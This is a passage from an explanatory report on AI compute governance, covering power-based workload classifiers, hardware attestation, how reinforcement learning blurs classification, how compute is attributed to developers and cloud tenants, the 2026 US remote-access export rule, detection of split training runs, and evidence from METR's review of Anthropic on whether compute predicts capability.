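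The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except 28 minutes of that time. Because the inference recording was so short, the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and undeclared non-AI jobs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The declared recordings must also be complete. When Kimpson left idle periods and prompt reading out of them, the monitor was in alarm for nearly all of the chip's idle time. A provider with hundreds of customers would have to record far more kinds of work, and nobody has tested how well the method works with that many.

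Kimpson's recordings also provided a test of whether Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, published in two versions, works on someone else's jobs. Although the new recordings came from the same type of GPU, one version labelled every window of prompt reading as training, while the other did so for only 2.4% of them. A high score on one set of jobs therefore does not reliably predict how well a classifier will do on another.

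Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment, so Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single meter at the data centre's power input could detect the pulse of a large training run. The pulse speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, and their method tracks these changes. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the meter averaged over one second, detection fell to 32% because the averaging smoothed out the pulse. Hourly electricity records would be too coarse to show it.

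Nobody has tested the method at a real data centre. Companies treat facility-level power data as proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues generated their data from a mathematical model. They had to build the inference part of the model themselves, without measured traces to check it against. They acknowledge that some ordinary work could set off the detector, including large batches of inference that repeat in a steady cycle.

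Another way to examine a chip is to give it a task and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, sent puzzles to GPUs and collected between 100 and 1,000 solutions per test. On an Nvidia T4, an older and much smaller chip, the answers took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and a larger model delayed them more. They also designed a test in which the chip has to use data stored in its own memory. A slow answer suggests that the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room. These delays show that a chip is busy or its memory is full. The language models in the timing tests were doing inference, so the tests don't show whether training would look different.

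All of these experiments are very small compared with a cluster of 100,000 chips:

| Experiment | Hardware | Amount of data | Main result | Distance from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Up to 8 GPUs in one server | 1,404 runs, 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accuracy | 12,500 times smaller |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | 100,000 times smaller |
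| Kimpson | One H200 | 23.4 hours | One false alarm in 8.8 hours, mostly idle | 100,000 times smaller |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | 200 five-minute readings each with and without a large training run | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms | No measurement at a real site |
| Monfared and colleagues | One T4 in the tests with language models | 100 to 1,000 solutions per test | Busy chips answer later | 100,000 times smaller |

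A cluster of 100,000 chips uses 117 GPU-hours in about four seconds. It may also run work that the experiments left out, such as inference for many users at once, which Rahman and Tajdari call a notable gap. The proposed Open Compute Verification Observatory would collect labelled recordings from large public clusters, which could help fill this gap.

Training could in one way be easier to detect on a large cluster than on a single chip, because the power draw swings widely only when many chips work in step. Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single A100, the rhythm of training changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, since there were no other chips to exchange data with. Rahman and Tajdari also got better results with several GPUs than with one, and they say their classifier learned to recognise traffic between the chips. It could only have done so indirectly, because none of the nine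 readings covers Nvidia's dedicated chip-to-chip links.

### Readings that an auditor could trust

The built-in readings cannot be assumed accurate when the operator is uncooperative, because the operator controls the software that reports them. Researchers have proposed three main remedies: authenticated readings, hardware attestation and independent sensors.

To authenticate its readings, the chip would sign each one with a secret key built into the hardware, and the signature would also show that the reading was fresh. Rahman and Tajdari add that the path from the sensor to the signing hardware needs protection, and that the auditor must be able to confirm that the monitoring program is the approved version. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that neither the protected path nor monitoring firmware that can prove its own identity exists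 yet. Monfared and colleagues note that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use.

Hardware attestation is closer to ordinary commercial use. A chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and someone elsewhere can check the signature. The H100's confidential-computing mode, which Heim and colleagues suggested using, includes a form of this. According to Monfared and colleagues, however, researchers have since reverse-engineered the mode and broken it cheaply in practice, and Nvidia says it is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. Existing attestation also does not show how heavily a chip was used or for what, so it would need additional functions before a monitor could rely on it to classify work.

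Independent sensors do not rely on the operator's software, and the instruments are already on sale. The unsolved problems are mostly practical. Gargiulo and Kulp expect an auditor to need physical access, tamper-resistant equipment and probably a continuous presence on site. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs might need 100,000 probes, since Kimpson did not test one probe on several chips at once. A few meters at the power input would be much cheaper, but they have been tested only in simulation. Power readings alone also give only a loose upper bound on how much undeclared computing a machine could be doing.

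The fastest probes also put privacy at risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and, in some cases, to reconstruct users' text. NVML's nine readings include none of the content a chip is processing, and a meter taking two readings a second for a whole building would presumably reveal much less than a probe on each chip. An auditor may therefore have to choose between instruments that are harder for the operator to interfere with and instruments that companies would accept.

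### Reinforcement learning blurs the categories

Even trustworthy readings would not settle how to classify reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and then learns from its scores. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides the work into decode, prefill and training. A chatbot service also does decode and prefill, so only the training phase distinguishes reinforcement learning from it.

Developers can arrange these parts in several ways. *RollVerify* (2026) has the same chips alternate between generating attempts and training on them, so a classifier's label should change back and forth during the run. It contrasts this with systems that run the two at once on separate groups of chips. In those systems, many of the chips would look like they were running inference from beginning to end. *CTRL* (2026) runs both on the same GPU at the same time, so the two traces would overlap.

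The best measurements come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, reported the average power that each H100 drew at different stages of its development:

| Stage | Power per GPU |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620–649 watts |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 560–660 watts |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 272–361 watts |
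| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | About 600 watts |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 130–220 watts |

The chips that updated the model drew far less power than the ones generating attempts, because they were idle about 75% of the time while waiting for attempts to train on. A monitor that assumed training always draws more power than inference would mistake the updating chips for inference and the generating chips for training.

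The reinforcement-learning run for the larger Olmo reasoning model used 68,500 GPU-hours to generate attempts and 27,400 to update the model. Morrison and colleagues call the generation "functionally identical" to large-scale inference. A classifier that correctly identified what each chip was doing would therefore count 71% of the run's GPU-hours as inference. A monitor that added up only the chips labelled as training would then greatly underestimate training compute.

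A meter at the power input might miss such a run too. Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for chips that update a model together, about once a second. In Olmo's reinforcement learning, generating a set of attempts took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and most of the chips never took part in an update.

A classifier might be able to use some differences between reinforcement learning and serving customers. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, explain that the two often use the same software, but reinforcement learning starts with a whole batch of tasks, whereas customers send requests at any time. The training chips also have to send the new version of the model to the generating chips after each update. A monitor could look for many answers that start together, a few slow ones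 at the end, and then a large transfer of data. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that generation, training and these transfers can place different demands on a chip's power supply. These papers are about making reinforcement learning faster or more energy-efficient, and they don't test whether an outsider could recognise it.

Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement-learning runs in their classification experiments, and the training jobs in both current-probe studies were fine-tuning. Apparently no one has published how often a classifier recognises reinforcement learning or mistakes ordinary customer traffic for it.

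For Olmo 3 this would have left a moderate gap, since reinforcement learning took 17% of the GPU-hours and pretraining about half. Reinforcement learning's share may well be larger at companies that have invested heavily in it. Also, most of the work a classifier correctly labelled as training would not belong to the run a regulator cares about. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of Olmo's GPU-hours, and a chip running a small experiment can look much like one helping to train the final model.

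Some of the work behind a new model involves no training. The Olmo team trained its models on Nvidia chips at a commercial data centre in Texas, but it also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer to generate text for the models to learn from. A classifier at Frontier could have correctly labelled every chip as running inference, but Frontier's operators would still have needed to know whose job it was and what that customer was doing elsewhere to connect the job with a new model.

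## Working out who is using the compute

Attribution means linking compute to the organisation that uses it. Up to five parties can be involved with a single chip: the company that owns it, the company that owns the building, the operator that runs the site, the cloud tenant that rents time on the chip, and the end user whose work runs on it. Sometimes one company fills all five roles. When several companies share them, each leaves different records, and outsiders mostly find records about owners and operators.

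### Five roles at two sites

Google seems to fill most of the roles at its data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, but the user is still uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, and dates the opening of each building. It names Google as the owner of the chips but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". The evidence it lists is satellite images, the cooling model, regulatory filings, and chip availability and efficiency, none of which shows whose jobs the chips are running.

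According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google expected about half of its 2025 computing capacity to go to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers (including Anthropic) and runs Google's Gemini models for companies. DeepMind shares the other half with other internal uses, including the recommender systems that choose which advertisements and videos people see. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work, including Gemini in the cloud, takes slightly under half of the total. On that estimate, labelling every Google site as DeepMind's would misattribute more than half of the compute.

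The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, involves more companies, but its user is better known. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, as both developer and operator. Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* traces a chain from the bank JPMorgan through Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl to Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and OpenAI.

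| Role | Google Omaha | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Google | Oracle |
| Building owner | Presumably Google | Apparently Crusoe and its investors |
| Operator | Presumably Google | Crusoe |
| Cloud tenant | Unknown, if there is one | OpenAI |
| Final user | Google DeepMind (speculative) | OpenAI's researchers and customers |

A site can be easier to follow when more companies are involved, because some of them report to investors. On 10 September, Oracle announced that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. This matched the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. Because Oracle owns the chips but doesn't run the facility, Epoch AI assumed that "delivered" meant the chips were ready for use, not just that the buildings were finished. Google has no similar delivery to announce at Omaha, unless it rents part of the site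 to a customer.

A site's user can also change, as it did when Anthropic moved into Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene. Even when analysts know who rents space at a site, they may not know how much of it the tenant uses, because the contracts are often secret.

Some arrangements don't fit the five roles. xAI and the coding company Cursor agreed to share the Colossus chips and develop models together, so a single training run could have two users. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but doesn't control the chips. Epoch AI estimates that counting this compute as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, or 50% at most. A monitor needs a consistent rule for these cases before comparing developers. If the aim is to notice new models early, it probably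 makes sense to attribute compute to whoever controls the job, which would leave Microsoft's inference out of OpenAI's total.

### How much the leading developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together used around 20% to 30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. It added up the three companies' compute and divided the sum by an estimate of all AI chips in service. Epoch AI described the result as more tentative than its usual data work.

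OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that the data centres it rented had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the last figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the specifications of Nvidia's servers and an assumed mix of chips. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud compute, $16 billion, by plausible rental prices gave a broadly similar result. The conversion assumes that OpenAI was reporting IT power. If it was reporting total facility power, its compute would be up to 30% lower.

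The evidence for Anthropic came partly from an internal memo at OpenAI, its main competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about 70% of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen towards the end of the year, and notes that it uses many of Amazon's relatively cheap Trainium chips. Anthropic was renting about 500,000 H100-equivalents at one Amazon campus in Indiana and many more elsewhere, so Epoch AI estimated its total at a million or more. For xAI, Epoch AI started with the roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents at the two Colossus sites and added an allowance for smaller sites.

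The world total is also uncertain. Companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some were not yet running. About 16 million were operational if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six.

In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave newer estimates for the end of 2025, which also covered Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's division for advanced AI:

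| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The medians for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI add up to 3.55 million, which is 22% of a world total of 16 million or 30% of a total of 12 million. Uncertainty about how long chips sit idle before they go into service can therefore account for most of the 20–30% range. It also affects another of Epoch AI's conclusions from May, that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Their medians add up to 6.13 million, which is 38% of the higher world total but 51% of the lower one.

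The intervals are widest for DeepMind and Meta's lab, whose parent companies own huge numbers of chips and divide them internally. The interval is narrowest for xAI, which mostly used its own sites. So outsiders can know a company's total capacity fairly well but know little about how much of it goes to advanced AI.

Chip ownership is a misleading guide to how much compute these five developers use. OpenAI may have used more than any other developer, but it owns very little hardware. Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, roughly three times as many as DeepMind probably used. Meta owns 2.3 million, more than twice its laboratory's share. Of the five, only xAI owned about as much compute as it used, and that changed when it rented out Colossus 1.

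If 16 million H100-equivalents were operational, users other than these five were using nearly 10 million of them, enough to build almost a hundred clusters like the example. Epoch AI suggests that these other users include smaller developers, companies that run openly available models, and people working on video, biology and robotics, but it doesn't try to break the total down. An undeclared training run by a little-known group could be part of this use.

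The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute may grow quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's AI compute tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those relative rates, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue without dramatic economic change, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But even with a smaller shift, reports from a few developers would cover much more of the world's compute than they do now.

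### Renting across borders

Maps of countries have a similar problem, because Chinese companies use about a million H100-equivalents abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

US export controls encouraged this arrangement. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers as the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries.

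Some Chinese AI companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) cites Reuters on whether those with operations in countries such as Malaysia obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences. On 31 May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on such purchases. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever the subsidiary receiving the chips is located.

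The Bureau of Industry and Security extended this approach from buyers to renters with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant amount of compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. If a data centre starts supplying such a company after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that were already doing so when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.

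"Significant" apparently means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 running 8-bit arithmetic, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of about 750 from TechCrunch.

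A group of 760 H100s would draw about 1 MW by the earlier rule of thumb, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. At 35% utilisation, the group would take about seven months to reach 10^25 FLOP and six years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than those that could quickly reach a compute threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. Under an earlier rule that the United States never enforced, companies could have exported more than twice as much without a licence.

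To comply, a provider has to know much more than the name on the contract:

| What the provider has to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly | The location of the ultimate parent's headquarters counts, even if the customer is elsewhere |
| Whom the customer is working for | The rule also covers customers that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one |
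| How much compute goes to companies covered by the rule | The limit applies to a total, including compute at linked sites |
| Whether the use has changed | A lawful arrangement can later require a licence |
| Whether the chips run only recommender systems | The rule exempts commercial recommender systems |

The second requirement may be the hardest. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's preamble covers a customer from an unrestricted country that is "training SI [super intelligence] models for" a company from a restricted one. (US government rules now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) A provider could verify who owns a Singaporean customer and still not know who had hired that customer to train a model.

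The exporter must be able to produce information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the centre can't or won't supply enough, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data-centre companies to screen customers' owners, obtain statements about whether customers will train models, and write audit rights and resale bans into contracts. It also recommends tracking the compute allocated to each group of related customers across linked sites. These records would be very useful for attribution if a regulator collected them.

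The recommender exemption means the provider must know something about the workload as well as the customer. The workload may be difficult to verify from chip measurements, because some recommender systems have designs similar to those of language models. According to Epoch AI, Instagram's feed runs on large transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content. Katten points out that the preamble and the rule seem to disagree about whether recommender services need a licence after 90 days.

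The rule will give the government some new information, but not a continuous record of compute use. The Bureau will receive licence applications and reports from exporters that rely on the recommender exemption. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports must include the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the number of chips and their TPP. The reports should help show who holds chips in those countries, but they record transactions rather than computing jobs. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has also said data centres there will have to disclose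 their GPU imports and power use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule's purpose is to prevent companies from getting around export restrictions. Early warning is not a stated aim. The summary refers to overseas data centres, so the rule doesn't appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

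The rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill, not yet law, to give it authority over remote access. The Bureau now maintains that a 2023 licence requirement already applied when a company from a restricted country used more than half of a data centre's compute. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so it is too early to tell how many providers will comply or how accurate their customer checks will be.

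### One job across several accounts

Even with good customer checks, a customer could divide a project among several providers to stay below the threshold at each, a problem Egan and Heim raise. This is a form of structuring, which also includes dividing a job among accounts or disguising it as another kind of work.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose detecting it by combining providers' records. They make five assumptions:

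1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, data traffic and chip activity without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers share information about large jobs with one another or with a central regulator, using customer identifiers instead of names if necessary.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

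Seferis and Fist's method first sorts jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist deliberately designed this test to flag too many jobs, because they think missing a training run would be worse than carrying out an unnecessary inspection.

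In the second step, the software collects all of a customer's possible training jobs from each period. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, since each may have continued the work of the last. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data, which suggests they were training one model. If a combined total exceeds the threshold for operations or speed, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

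The threshold for individual jobs has to be much lower than the legal one to catch the parts of a divided run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations, compared with the legal threshold of 10^26. The example cluster would reach 10^24 in about four hours.

Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold low enough that a developer staying below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. By then, they argue, the rest of the field would have moved ahead. Training a 10^26 FLOP model over three years requires only about 1,500 H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation. Many ordinary customers could have that much compute, so the method might lead to a lot of inspections. Seferis and Fist expect the cost to be manageable because few companies can afford frontier training, but they don't estimate how many legitimate jobs the method would flag.

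They argue that a developer can add misleading activity to disguise a training run, but the run still needs a certain amount of computation, speed and communication. Thresholds on these quantities should therefore catch it even if a classifier would mistake it for something else. This avoids some of the difficulties of recognising training from a chip's power use, but it flags more work that isn't training.

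Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical". They based this on reasoning about scenarios and did not test the method on real or simulated cloud records, so it has no measured rate of misses or false alarms.

The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth assumptions, about customer identity and shared records. The procedure starts from a customer's identifier and gathers the jobs listed under it. If a developer disguises its identity, as Heim and colleagues warned it could, and nobody connects its accounts, the procedure will total each account separately. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers only partly share the necessary information today, and that an international arrangement would require political agreement among governments.

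The first assumption also looks weaker than it did. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and far more than ten providers could presumably supply the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run. Google, Meta and SpaceX can also train on their own chips, so a regulator would have to require the same records from them directly.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if a future form of training hardly required separate groups of chips to communicate. They think such training is unlikely to work for frontier models soon, but the experiments they cite are from 2023 and 2024 and used models of up to a billion parameters. They recommend that governments follow this research and adjust the thresholds, and suggest that checks built into the hardware might become necessary.

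They also treat data leaving a training job as suspicious, because training normally stays inside one cluster. But SpaceX reportedly tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres for its own work, so traffic between sites can have an innocent explanation.

### What happened when Cambridge mapped Bitcoin mining

Researchers have already made a heat map of Bitcoin mining by collecting data from intermediaries called mining pools. Miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses, and the Bitcoin network rewards a correct guess with new coins. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. The machines have to connect to the pool's servers, so the pool can see their internet addresses, which usually indicate a country.

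In 2020 the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance began publishing a Bitcoin Mining Map, using location data from several large mining pools. The map showed each country's share of the hashrate, the number of guesses miners make per second. These pools had only about a third of the world's hashrate, and the centre assumed the rest was distributed similarly. A cloud provider could make a comparable map from its customers' connections. Like the Bitcoin map, it would show apparent locations but not ownership.

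The locations were sometimes wrong because miners could connect through virtual private networks and other relays, which replace the user's internet address with their own. Cambridge warned that the shares for Germany and Ireland were probably much too high for this reason, as it had found little evidence of large mining operations in either country. It also considered the figure for China's Zhejiang province unreliable and redistributed that share among the other provinces.

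China's 2021 crackdown on mining tested the map. The country's recorded share fell from about 75% in September 2019 to 34% in June 2021, then to zero in July and August. In September it jumped back to about 22%, second only to the United States. Miners seem very unlikely to have shut down completely and then rebuilt that much capacity in a month. Cambridge concluded that many had kept working in secret, at first using foreign relays to hide their location and later making less effort to hide it.

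Much of the decline was real, however. The whole Bitcoin network's hashrate, which anyone can estimate from public records, fell by 38% in June 2021. This gave Cambridge an independent check on what the pools reported. AI has no equivalent public measure of worldwide computing, so an error in a map of AI users could be harder to notice.

The correction also came late. Cambridge didn't publish the September figure until May 2022, and until then the latest version of the map showed no mining in China.

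## How well compute predicts AI capability

Identifying who ran a large job helps with early warning only if the job's size indicates what the resulting model can do. In 2024 there were good reasons to think it did, at least for general-purpose models. Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging, though much of it comes from one company, Anthropic.

### Scaling laws and the first filter

The case for compute starts from scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's errors shrink as its training compute grows. Researchers measure the errors as loss, the quantity that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed to limit. The relationship usually has roughly this form:

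loss = floor + k × (training compute)^−b

The floor represents the part of the text that no model could predict, and k and b are constants that researchers fit to earlier, smaller runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the gap between the loss and the floor, and a hundred times would remove about 21%. These reductions are expensive, but a developer can forecast them before paying for the run.

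The formula relates compute only to loss. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that lower loss tends to bring more capability, which tends to bring more risk. But they consider compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

They therefore want compute thresholds to act as a first filter. When a developer crosses one, the regulator takes a closer look, and tests of the model help determine which safety measures it needs. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training begins, the calculation takes little work, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more informative, but they require a trained model.

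The same year, Hooker objected that such thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agreed that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, but they expected this to happen gradually and advised regulators to update the thresholds.

A first filter can tolerate some false alarms, since each one leads to little more than an unnecessary evaluation. Misses are more serious because a dangerous model below the threshold is never evaluated.

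### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is the most detailed outside test so far of what drives a leading developer's progress. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's own summary, the investigators interviewed staff and saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones.

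To measure capability, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the public index. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this equation:

expected score = σ(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The software fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the scores, which lets analysts compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Training compute isn't in the equation, so any link between compute and capability has to come from the data.

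The index reduces many abilities to one number, which depends on the choice of benchmarks. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Anthropic's version adds internal benchmarks that outsiders can't check.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a wider interval, about 1.3 to 3, for METR's overall conclusion, which compares the recent rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

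The ratio also depends on when the faster period is assumed to start. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports two estimates Anthropic made earlier in the year. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) if the trend changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (a ratio of 4.28) if it changed with Opus 4.6. The second estimate relies on only about two months of progress, so the first deserves more weight.

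Later figures also suggest faster progress. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists AECI scores of 175.8 for an unreleased model in August and 186.3 for another in November. Claude models' scores had taken eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025, to rise by the same 10.5 points. A comparison of two models is noisy, but this one implies that progress was 2.7 times as fast, a ratio near the top of METR's interval.

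METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute may still have grown at its usual pace and contributed to progress as before. But a monitor that tracked only the growth rate of Anthropic's training compute would have shown no reason for alarm in the year when progress roughly doubled.

The company's public releases were also a poor guide to its progress. METR's estimate draws on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

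### What caused the acceleration

METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing part of the research. Some of the evidence is soft, since it comes from informal polls and interviews. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast. If the staff estimates were right, something other than staff time must have been holding research back, and the supply of compute for experiments is an obvious candidate.

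Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pursues this point. METR puts AI's share of the acceleration at 80%, but a company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to buy them more chips. Tadepalli uses a simple model of research:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI. Once Tadepalli allows for the growth in research compute, AI's share falls below 50%.

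Anthropic's accounts make this plausible. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's spending on research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Under Tadepalli's equation, five times the research compute would double the rate of progress even if labour stayed the same. This growth can't be the whole explanation, because research compute was presumably also growing before October 2025, when progress was steady. But the estimate does suggest that tracking total research compute might have revealed something that tracking individual training runs would have missed.

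The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page that dates from 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year after OpenAI's, perhaps simply because Anthropic adopted the same technique later.

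Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of an acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

The explanation fits Anthropic less well in 2026. Its pretraining loss has fallen quickly this year, and reinforcement learning can't be the cause because it comes after pretraining and leaves that loss unchanged. According to 凤凰网, the loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by another 0.025 in the seven months from April to November 2026. So at least part of the recent progress came from better pretraining.

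Outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions. According to thezvi, these included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, where a shortage of compute would presumably show up. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR also admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

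ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers go faster as reasons for the redactions. The risk of helping other developers is serious, but the redactions leave METR as the only outside check on the company's account. That check was useful because METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

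### Frontier models below the threshold

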